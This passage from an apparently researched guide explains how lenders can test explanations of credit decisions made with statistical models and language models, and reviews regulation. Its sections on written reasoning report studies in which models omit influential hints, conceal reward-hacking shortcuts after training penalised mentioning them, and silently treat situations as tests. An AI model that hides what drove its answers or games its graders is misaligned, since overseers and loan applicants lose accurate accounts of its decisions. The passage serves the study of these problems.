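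If the language model makes the decision, the lender gives it the whole file and the lending policy. Suppose it refuses the loan and cites her card balances and missed payment. Both reasons are sensible and supported by the file, but the old note may have been decisive. If so, the notice omits a principal reason and violates Regulation B. The lender can't tell from the notice, because the stated reasons are more text generated by the same network.

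If the language model only reads the documents, it fills in a form with her income, debt payments, missed payments and card use. A scorecard then calculates her score from the form. It starts at 600 and subtracts 30 for a missed payment, half a point for each percentage point of her card limits in use, and 3 points for each percentage point by which her debt payments exceed 35% of her income. She has 26 paydays a year, so her monthly income is $4,225, and her debt payments are 40% of it. Her score is 600 − 30 − 40 − 15 = 515, and she passes because the pass mark is 510.

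Now suppose the language model treats "every two weeks" as twice a month and records her income as $3,900. Her debts then take 43.3% of it, so she loses 25 points instead of 15, and the lender refuses her with a score of 505. The reasons on her notice accurately describe the scorecard's calculation, but one of them rests on a false figure. The mistake is in a single number that anyone can compare with the employer's letter. If the lender shows her the $3,900, she can spot the mistake herself. The note about the earlier refusal can't affect the result, because the form has no box for it.

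That protection disappears if the form has a box for "financial stability, from 1 to 5". The language model could give her a 2 because of the note, and the scorecard would use the 2 as if it were a fact. A lender using this design should limit the form to facts a person could look up in the file.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a method called Faithful CoT that divides the work in a similar way. The language model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program gives the answer. The program therefore shows how the answer was calculated, although the translation can still be wrong. Young notes that the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that can't be written as a program.

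For the third design, suppose the pass mark is 530, so the applicant is refused with her correct score of 515. The lender's software lists that she lost 40 points for card use, 30 for the missed payment and 15 for debt payments. A language model turns the list into a letter. It might write "missed payments" when there was only one, put debt payments first although they lost her the fewest points, or add that her income is too low, which the software didn't calculate. It might also tell her, "Bringing your card balances below 60% of your limits would have been enough." At 60% she would have scored 525 and still failed, because she needed to reach 50% to pass.

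A language model that rewords reasons also can't correct them. If the lender calculated them badly from a complex model, the letter will still contain the wrong reasons, worded more fluently.

### Why written reasoning need not be the cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called *chain of thought*. To some extent this text is part of the calculation. The network produces one word (or piece of a word) at a time, using its earlier words as input, so on a long sum it may depend on the steps it has written down. But the original file is also part of the input each time, so the note about the earlier refusal can influence the word "refuse" directly, even if the written reasoning never mentions the note.

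*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. The text may be a rationalisation of an answer that the network had in effect already reached. It may serve as working space that helps the calculation without describing it. It may also carry information in a code that a human reader would miss.

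Researchers can test how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning by altering that reasoning. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The results varied considerably from task to task. A lender could delete the paragraph about card balances from the reasoning in its loan file and let the model finish from there. If the model still refuses the loan, the refusal didn't depend on that paragraph.

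The connection is weaker still if the lender asks for reasons only after the decision, because text written afterwards can't have influenced it. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) checked explanations of this kind for consistency. For example, if an explanation names a change that would reverse the answer, making that change should reverse it. The pass rate depended heavily on the model and the dataset. The paper also warns against trusting free-form explanations that can't be checked this way, which would include most letters to applicants.

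### The hint experiments

The best-known test of written reasoning is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included an expert's supposed opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

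When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. Rewarding a model for correct answers made its reasoning somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning included this less than 2% of the time.

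Both models are now old. Young repeated the experiment in 2026 on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and similar hints. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and was not strongly related to model size.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly double its earlier result, partly because Young's hints were more explicit and perhaps because the judging was more generous. Classifying the same 10,276 cases a second way raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%.

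The differences between hints may be more useful to a lender. When the hint was that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, the reasoning acknowledged it only 35.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for hints based on a stolen answer key. The note in the loan file is more like the earlier-conversation hint, because it reports a past decision on the same question. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, acknowledged 84.9% of hints overall but only 16.7% of earlier-conversation hints.

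Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is normally the only part a user sees. This comparison relied on keywords, so the figures are approximate.

| Model | Hint acknowledged in the reasoning | Hint acknowledged in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
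| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 87.5% | 28.6% |

A lender that stores the reasoning therefore has much better evidence of what influenced a decision than the answer alone provides. If it sends the applicant only the answer, she may not learn of a reason that is in the lender's records.

### Information buried in documents

In the hint experiments, the hint was part of the question, but the important information in a loan file is usually in a bank statement, an email or a record that software has fetched. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, along with clues to what the user would like to hear. Some clues were in the user's message,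 and others came from a software tool. Some stated the preference outright, while others, such as a browsing history, required the model to infer it.

To pass the researchers' test, a model's reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the clue, not just mention the clue. All 15 models passed less often when the clue came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message, with gaps ranging from 8 to 77 percentage points. They also passed less often when the clue was raw material than when it was a plain statement.

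A model whose reasoning is usually frank can still be influenced silently in many cases. The share of all cases with silent influence is:

silent share = share of answers that follow the clue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records it)

If half of the answers follow the clue and the reasoning records this in 60% of them, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the clue with no record of it in the reasoning.

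Instructions did not reliably narrow the gap between tool and message. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed it for only seven of the 15, sometimes by making the reasoning about messages less transparent. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without planted clues. In some cases, a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and argued differently for each. A lender can test for this by asking "Should we approve this loan?" in one session and "Should we refuse this loan?" in another. A model that answers yes to both can produce a plausible argument for either decision.

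These percentages can't be applied directly to lending, because exam questions and political opinions differ from loan files. But they show that a lender can't assume a model's stated reasoning is complete, especially when the model works from raw documents.

### When training penalises the reasoning

An accident at Google suggests that a lender who tries to solve this problem by training the model to reason properly could make the problem worse. Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning during training. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault.

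Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

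Google analysed this small run, which didn't contribute to any product, to estimate how training affects written reasoning. A lender could easily repeat the mistake. If its compliance staff reject any draft that mentions a note of an applicant's earlier refusal, and the lender trains the model on their verdicts, the model may learn to leave the note out of its reasoning but still use it in its decisions. Removing the note from the file would be cheaper and more effective.

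### Newer models may be harder to read

As models improve, they can do more of the work without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could make written reasoning less useful to a monitor: solving problems without it and controlling what it contains. Better basic training and some design changes made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over it. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

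Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's models have generally been better than OpenAI's at controlling their reasoning, and that nobody knew this about Gemini 3.1 Pro when it came out because the benchmark for measuring this ability did not exist yet.

Published test results don't help buyers much. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some, but they measure and report faithfulness differently. A lender comparing two models would have to run the same tests on both.

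### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can examine a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads a file, instead of relying on what it writes. Activations contain information that may never appear in the model's text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together, one to describe activations in words and the other to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The reconstruction is poor if the description leaves out too much, so training favours informative descriptions.

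Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it did. The method can also reveal traits of a user that the model has inferred from context, such as gender or occupation. A lender would want to know whether its model had inferred an applicant's sex or religion from her bank statements. But finding that information in the activations would not prove that it affected the decision. The lender would still have to change the clues in the statements and see whether the decision changed.

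The descriptions can also be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than faithful description. They may include plausible details that the activations don't support. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason Lindsey gives for urgency is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

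Lindsey's team has also shifted from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind. Lenders shouldn't plan on having a complete explanation of a language model's decision soon.

Access is a more immediate obstacle. As Orgad and colleagues point out, most methods for reading internal activity require a model's weights and activations, which companies with proprietary models seldom share. A lender that rents a proprietary model over the internet therefore can't use these methods, though a lender that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can use them if it has the specialists. For now, the sensible use is to flag files that need a closer look. Lenders should not copy a description of activations into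 an adverse action notice.

### Checks a lender can run

The most useful check needs no access to the model's insides. The lender changes one fact in the file, runs the model again and sees whether the decision changes. It should change facts that the model cited and facts that it didn't. If correcting the missed payment makes no difference but deleting the old note turns the refusal into an approval, the stated reasons are in trouble. (If either of two facts would be enough for a refusal, the lender has to change both.)

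One rerun isn't enough, because a language model can give different answers to an identical file. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises faithfulness tests that ignore this. If the model refuses our applicant in 70% of runs, two runs of the same file will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, so a single changed answer after deleting the note is weak evidence that the note affected the decision. If the model refuses her in 14 of 20 runs with the note and 5 of 20 without it, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

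Those runs would also show whether her refusal was partly luck, which would be a worse problem. If the model approved her in six of 20 runs on the unaltered file, no list of facts about her could fully explain the refusal. A scorecard at least gives the same form the same score every time.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a related test of whether explanations are informative. An observer sees the model's answer and predicts its answer to a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. A lender could give half its underwriters the reasons for 50 refusals, give the other half only the refusals, and ask both groups what the model would do if each applicant's card balances were 20 points lower.

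Another check is to tie each sentence to a source record. Next to "Your monthly income is $3,900", the software would show the employer's letter with the relevant line highlighted, so a person could see that the letter gives a fortnightly figure. This catches invented facts and misread documents, so it works well when the language model only extracts features. It does little when the language model makes the decision, because the card balances and the missed payment are both on her credit report and would pass the check even if the note had caused the refusal.

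A fixed template is the safest way to word the reasons that the law requires. The lender's software picks the reason codes, prints the approved sentence for each in the right order, and fills in any figures from the record. A language model adds nothing here, since a lender needs only a few dozen sentences and can have lawyers and customers check them in advance. If the lender lets a language model write the surrounding letter, ordinary software can confirm that the required sentences are still there word for word. The lender also needs to check what the model has added, such as the false promise about 60% card use.

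### The case for using them anyway

Language models can use information that scorecards leave out. A self-employed applicant may have a year of invoices and bank statements showing irregular income that doesn't fit well on a standard form. An underwriter could read the documents, but that might cost too much for a small loan. A language model could extract the figures cheaply and let the lender consider people it would otherwise turn away.

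Written reasoning is also informative, even when it is incomplete. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models' explanations of their own answers helped observers predict the models' behaviour. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can be useful for monitoring without exactly matching the model's internal calculation. If the reasoning contains "She lives in a poor area, so refuse", the lender has learned something important, but it can't infer from the absence of such a sentence that the address played no part.

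Human underwriters' notes may also differ from how they reached a decision. But a lender can run a language model on 40 versions of the same file in an afternoon without the model remembering earlier versions, which isn't possible with an underwriter. A language model's reasoning may therefore be easier to test than a person's, provided the lender runs the tests and doesn't accept fluent prose in their place.

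### Which design for which decision?

For credit refusals in the US, the evidence favours having a language model extract facts from documents, a scorecard or another tested model make the decision, and templates state the reasons. The law requires lenders to give accurate principal reasons, and language models' written reasoning has too often left out what changed the answer. The same arrangement suits insurance pricing and the screening of job applicants. A language model can record that a candidate's CV lists four years of Python, and a fixed rule can compare this with the job's requirements. If the language model rates the candidate's "overall fit" instead, the employer relies on an unexplained judgement.

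Letting a language model make its own recommendation is easier to defend when the reader can check the answer independently. A doctor mainly needs the test results and guideline passages that support a suggested diagnosis, and these can be useful even if the model reached it some other way. A security analyst can open the logs behind an alert. Both should record their own view before seeing the model's, because people using a chatbot in the drone experiment readily abandoned correct answers. In lending, a language model could alert an underwriter to refused applications that look promising, as suggested earlier for a neural network.

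Rewording is most useful after the notice has gone out. An applicant may ask what "card limits in use" means, or ask in Spanish where to dispute a missed payment, and a chatbot can help with both. It should not work out figures or predictions itself. If she asks what card balance would have got her approved, the chatbot should run the scorecard and give her the result, which is 50% of her card limits.

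## When is an explanation good enough for a business?

Bank supervisors in the US and Canada expect a bank to understand its models, test them and make someone responsible for them, but they set no minimum standard for explanations and largely leave the bank to decide how good one has to be. A company that builds or buys a model for a trust-critical product therefore needs its own tests, and it should write them before it knows which models will pass.

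### What US supervisors ask of banks

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, guidance for US banks on managing their models. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation. A bank checks a model's *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether its design and assumptions make sense. It compares the model's predictions with what happened, and monitors the model for signs that it no longer works as expected. The guidance also keeps *effective challenge*, which is critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and the standing to get the faults fixed.

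Explanations matter mainly for conceptual soundness. The agencies accept that checking the theory behind a model may be impractical, and suggest using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others instead. For example, a validator could use feature attributions to check whether a boosted-tree model relies on sensible features. The agencies don't recommend a particular measure or say what result would be acceptable.

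Most of the other changes give banks more freedom, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) sets out in detail.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with $1 billion or more in assets | Banks with over $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general | Complex quantitative methods only |
| Validators' independence | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
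| Boards and internal audit | Detailed lists of duties | General principles |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. They now say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following SR 26-2, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A bank that gives inaccurate reasons for refusing credit violates Regulation B whether or not it follows the guidance.

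The definition of model risk has narrowed too. In 2011, the Federal Reserve warned banks about the "adverse consequences (including financial loss)" of decisions based on faulty models. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A false reason on a notice may seriously harm the applicant while causing the bank almost no financial loss, so a bank could manage model risk well under this definition and still give little attention to its notices.

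The agencies' guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, because both are new and changing fast. The agencies expect each bank to set controls for these systems through its general risk management. If a language model reads an applicant's payslips and a statistical scorecard makes the lending decision, the guidance can apply to the scorecard but not to the language model, even though a mistake by either could cause a refusal.

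### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC, which supervises national banks, addressed part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call artificial intelligence, so the term doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest.

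Explainability is only one of nine factors that a bank may consider when it classifies the risk of a particular use, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Others include how much the decision matters and whether the bank can reverse it. The OCC also warns that opaque systems can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law, and that banks' legal obligations stay the same. Six months earlier, the agency had listed "lack of explainability" first among the governance challenges of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

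A lender's controls on a system should depend on the possible consequences of using it, not on how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a language model that can refuse loans needs much stricter checks than one that summarises meetings.

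The OCC's framework sets no standard that an examiner could enforce, and the agency doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) gives the agency's reasons. The technology is changing rapidly and banks keep finding new uses, so the OCC plans to update the framework regularly. It also wants to be neutral between technologies and require safe, sound and lawful conduct whatever tools a bank uses.

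Better Markets (2026), a non-profit group in Washington that campaigns for stricter oversight of finance, thinks this leaves borrowers unprotected. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports its three main criticisms:

- The framework doesn't address the risk that a model will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. If a lender can't explain a refusal, asked Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's AI work, "how can a bank claim its processes are credible?"
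- It leaves out the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks.
- It is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

The first criticism is the most serious. Applicants are better protected than it suggests, because Regulation B still requires accurate reasons, but the framework gives examiners no way to check them. On the second, the framework does mention boards, but Morrison Foerster's summary describes only what they *may* do, such as naming accountable executives. The third looks like a drafting problem. The OCC says in one place that banks needn't decide separately how much AI risk to accept, and in another that boards may do so. The two statements are compatible, but they don't help a bank decide what to do.

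Better Markets also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. US applicants already have a legal right to an explanation. The audits would change more, because they would show whether the explanations are true.

### Canada and the Bank for International Settlements

A new version of *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and explicitly includes AI and machine learning. The current version applies only to deposit-taking institutions, while the new one will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. Companies asked OSFI to narrow its definition of a model, but OSFI left it "intentionally broad". The guideline doesn't prohibit any modelling approach, according to Mondaq's *OSFI Quarterly Release*.

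The definition of a model from OSFI, the Canadian regulator, comes close to requiring an explanation. It gives a model three components, the third of which presents results in a form that is "useful and meaningful to business lines and control functions". If underwriters can't tell what a score means, the fault is therefore in the model and not only in staff training. The definition doesn't mention applicants, so a bank would need to look to consumer law for what it owes them.

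In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that supervisors should let banks use models they can't fully explain if those models perform better, provided the banks assess the risks and have adequate safeguards. They suggest tighter limits for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, such as allowing complex AI only for certain kinds of exposure.

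This trade-off is reasonable for a model that forecasts a bank's own losses, because the bank can hold more capital in case the forecast is wrong. It isn't reasonable when a US lender refuses credit, because the lender must give accurate reasons even if the model predicts well.

### Six tests of an explanation

A company can check whether an explanation is faithful to the model, stable, specific, understood by its reader, usable, and reproducible later.

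| Test | One way to measure it | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Correct the features behind each reason and see whether the score improves more than it does for features picked at random | The notice blames card use, but correcting it hardly changes the score |
| Stable | Repeat the calculation, then make tiny changes to the application, and count how often the reasons change | Two applicants whose card balances differ by $10 get different main reasons |
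| Specific | Ask two employees to mark the records that each reason refers to | One marks a late payment and the other a bankruptcy |
| Understood | Ask people like the intended readers what each reason means | Readers think "credit use" means how often they shop |
| Usable | Put an error in a sample file and count how many readers find and report it | Readers suspect an error but can't tell where to report it |
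| Reproducible | Have someone new rebuild last year's notices from the stored records | The rebuilt notice gives different reasons |

A validator can try the explanation software on a scorecard before testing its faithfulness on a complex model, because the scorecard's table of points gives the right answers. The software is unfit for use if it gets these wrong, and even if it gets them right, it may still fail on the complex model, as LIME did in the Stanford study.

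Stability can conflict with faithfulness. If a model subtracts 40 points as soon as card use passes 50%, applicants at 49% and 51% should receive different reasons. When a tiny change in an applicant's data alters the reasons, the validator should check whether the score jumped too. If it did, the explanation may be right, and the lender should ask whether the jump makes sense. If the score hardly moved, the explanation method is more likely to be at fault.

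A small test with readers is enough for a lender to reject a bad phrase, but not to show that nearly everyone understands a good one. If 27 of 30 people understand a reason, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all applicants who would understand it runs from about 74% to 97%. The test readers also have to resemble applicants, because compliance staff will understand a term like "revolving utilization" much better than applicants do.

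Usability applies to the whole notice, including the accompanying records and contact details. A lender must not select reasons by how usable they are, because the notice has to include every principal reason, even one the applicant can't change. For an underwriter, an explanation is usable if it helps them rely on the model appropriately.

The pass marks are a matter of judgement. A lender might accept that a minor fourth reason changes in 10% of repeat calculations but allow almost no changes in the first reason. It shouldn't average the six results, because a clear and specific notice is useless if its reasons are false.

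### NIST's four principles

In 2021, the US standards institute NIST published a shorter list in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues). The *explanation* principle requires a system to give evidence or reasons for its results, but sets no standard for their quality. *Meaningful* requires that the intended audience can understand the explanation, and *explanation accuracy* requires that it correctly reflect how the system produced the result. *Knowledge limits* requires the system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its result.

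Two of these match the tests for understanding and faithfulness. NIST has no separate principle for stability, usability or reproducibility, which matter more to a company that makes thousands of decisions and may have to defend any of them. But none of the six tests covers NIST's principle of knowledge limits, so a company should ask whether the model was fit to score this person before it tests the explanation. Suppose a lender trained its model only on people with at least two years of credit history, then uses it to score someone who arrived in the country last month. The lender shouldn't rely on that score, even if the reasons given for it are faithful, stable and clear.

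### Ranking explanation methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to turn legal duties into a score for each explanation method. They chose ten post hoc methods that work with any type of model and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT produced the first ratings. The researchers then checked them against published studies and changed every one.

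The researchers, one of whom is a legal expert, also decided which properties each part of the Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The properties belong to three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. For each group, the score is:

group score = Σ (legal weight × rating ÷ 5) ÷ Σ legal weights

The final score is the average score of the groups that the law requires. A method is ineligible if it gives the wrong kind of explanation, such as a description of the whole model when the law requires reasons for one decision.

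Under Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, SHAP and Anchors came first and second.

| Property | Legal weight | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only features that mattered | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Leaves out no feature that mattered | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Stable | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Hard to manipulate | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Short | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Final score | | 0.80 | 0.68 |

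SHAP scores 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, an average of 0.80. It also ranks first for the Act's requirements on technical documentation (0.76) and on instructions and human oversight (0.84). LIME scores only 0.40 under Article 86.

Anchors came second because its short rules raised its average, even though it got the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers treat as mandatory. If a method had to score at least 3 on every required property, only SHAP and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build if-then rules, would qualify under Article 86. That test seems closer to how a legal requirement works, since a court wouldn't accept an unreliable explanation just because it was short.

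SHAP's high faithfulness ratings apply to exact values, and Sovrano and colleagues note that approximations can be less faithful. A lender with hundreds of features has to use approximations. If poor ones reduced both of SHAP's faithfulness ratings to 3 and its stability rating to 2, its score would fall to 0.58, well behind Anchors. The researchers found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't alter the rankings, but they didn't test changes to the ratings, which are more doubtful than the weights.

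The study leaves out inherently interpretable models that make the decision themselves, so a lender can't use it to choose between SHAP and a scorecard. The researchers also didn't test any explanations on readers. Their study is useful for shortlisting methods, and they are right to warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

### Does a refusal need a justification instead?

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, thinks this kind of ranking measures the wrong thing. He argues that technical explanations meet developers' needs and that giving them to consumers creates a "regulatory fiction", in which the company formally complies with the law but the consumer learns nothing she can use.

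Górski's argument depends on the difference between how someone reaches a decision and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts and the law and show how the verdict follows, but she isn't expected to describe her thought process. If she relied on an expert witness, she can't just say that the expert decided the case. Górski holds a bank that relies on a credit score to the same standard.

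To justify refusing a loan, a bank might state that the applicant's card balances are at 82% of her limits, that its policy treats anything above 60% as a serious risk, and that past borrowers above that level defaulted three times as often as others. It would then connect these facts to its legal duty to assess whether she can repay. She could dispute the 82% figure, the policy or the evidence for it.

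Górski also disagrees with Sovrano and colleagues about which law applies. They use credit scoring as an example of a high-risk system under the AI Act. He says Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides the right to an explanation. That is a good reading for ordinary consumer loans, but it may be too broad for mortgages, which the directive doesn't cover, when an underwriter rather than the software makes the final decision.

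His evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in his title. He cites research, some of it his own, in which lawyers struggled to interpret the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP. They saw text with highlights on the words that had influenced a classifier, which looked nothing like a legal argument. This is a good reason not to send applicants raw output. But applicants might still understand "You missed two card payments this year", even if a lender had used SHAP to select that reason.

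Górski would keep the model's details hidden and focus the explanation on the model's role in the bank's procedure. This brings back the danger that a bank will justify a refusal with facts that had little to do with the decision. He cites courts that accepted general information about a system, including one in Amsterdam in 2023, but the EU's Court of Justice has since required companies to explain what they did with the person's own data. He also suggests that language models, supported by a layer of logical rules, could write the justifications. These justifications would carry the same danger.

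A lender needs an explanation that describes its model faithfully and a decision it can defend. Sovrano and colleagues compare how faithfully different methods describe a model, but don't consider whether its use of a feature is defensible. Górski examines whether the decision is defensible, but offers no way to check that the stated grounds were the real ones. If a lender can't justify its reliance on a feature, it should remove the feature from the model rather than search for a better-sounding reason.

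### Buying a model from a vendor

Many companies buy their models, and the vendor may refuse to reveal the code, the data or the method. SR 26-2 acknowledges this but still applies its principles to bought models. A bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, have its own staff or an outside party validate it, and monitor its results. Canada takes the same approach. Its new guideline refers to models and services from outside suppliers at least five times, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *OSFI New E-23 Model Risk Management Guidelines*.

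A buyer can do most of the tests above without the model's code, as long as it can run the model many times on altered applications. The price of those runs can determine whether anyone does the tests. Suppose a validator wants to check 300 refusals with exact Shapley values for ten groups of features, comparing each applicant with 50 approved borrowers. That takes about 51,000 runs per refusal, or 15 million in all. At one cent a run, the check would cost over $150,000. A buyer should therefore negotiate a flat price for testing before signing the contract.

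The contract should also cover:

- a list of the model's features and where the data for each come from
- the reference population behind any reasons that the vendor supplies
- notice of every change to the model, with time to test it
- access to old versions for as long as customers can bring a claim
- permission to show confidential details to an outside validator, a regulator or a court

The last item matters in the EU, where a company can't use trade secrecy to withhold an explanation from the authorities. According to Górski, courts have tended to let individuals learn which kinds of data and main factors a system used, but not its source code or exact parameters. Most vendors can accept this. If a vendor also keeps the principal reasons secret, a US lender can't lawfully use its system to refuse credit.

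Some vendors supply reasons with every score. The lender then doesn't have to calculate them, but it still has to do the testing. Like a credit bureau's key factors, these reasons explain only the vendor's score.

### Records and signatures

Regulation B requires a US lender to keep a consumer's application, the information it used to evaluate it and the reasons it gave for 25 months after notifying her of the decision. She has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that deletes its records after 25 months could be unable to defend its decision for nearly three years, so keeping them for five years is safer.

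To reproduce an explanation later, the lender needs more than the application and the letter. For each decision, it should be able to retrieve:

- every figure in the application, with its source and date
- the features calculated from those figures, the score and the pass mark
- the versions of the model, the explanation software, the reference population and the list of reason codes, with any random seed
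- the contribution of every feature, including those that didn't reach the notice
- the notice as sent
- any human decision, and whether the person made it before or after seeing the score

A language model may give a different answer when it is rerun on the same file, so the lender also has to save the instructions, the documents and the model's full output from the original decision. These records contain a lot of private information, so the lender should restrict who can see them. An EU lender also needs a reason for keeping them as long as it does.

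Someone then has to decide whether the explanation is good enough. SR 26-2 advises banks to assign clear responsibility for each stage and to watch for conflicts of interest, such as those between developers and validators. Internal audit normally checks whether this process works, without repeating the validators' tests. The OCC's framework says a bank may also name an accountable executive and an owner for each use of AI.

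In practice, no single person can judge all six tests. The validator can sign off on faithfulness and stability, and a compliance lawyer on whether the reasons are specific enough. The person who ran the reader tests can sign off on understanding and usability, and whoever manages the records can confirm that old notices can be reproduced. The executive in charge of lending decides whether to use the model, but shouldn't be able to overrule a failed test alone. SR 26-2 no longer contains detailed advice on reporting lines, so a bank could have its validators report to this executive. It would be unwise to rely on the validators' signatures if the executive's bonus depends on loan volume.

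SR 26-2 also allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent, with extra limits or monitoring. The lender can't apply this exception to its notices, because Regulation B requires accurate reasons from the first refusal. The lender therefore has to finish testing the explanation before launch, even if other parts of the validation are incomplete.

### One refused loan, four checks

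Suppose a lender buys a boosted-tree model that estimates each applicant's risk of default, and accepts anyone at or below 10%. It refuses a self-employed applicant whose estimated risk is 14%. The average for approved borrowers is 6%, so the lender has to explain a gap of 8 percentage points. Her card balances account for 3.6 points, her missed payments for 2.4, her short time in her current work for 1.2 and everything else for 0.8. The refusal notice lists the first three as reasons.

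| Audience | What the lender checks | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Can she understand the reasons and find an error? | 27 of 30 test readers understood all three reasons, and her notice lists the records behind each one | Pass |
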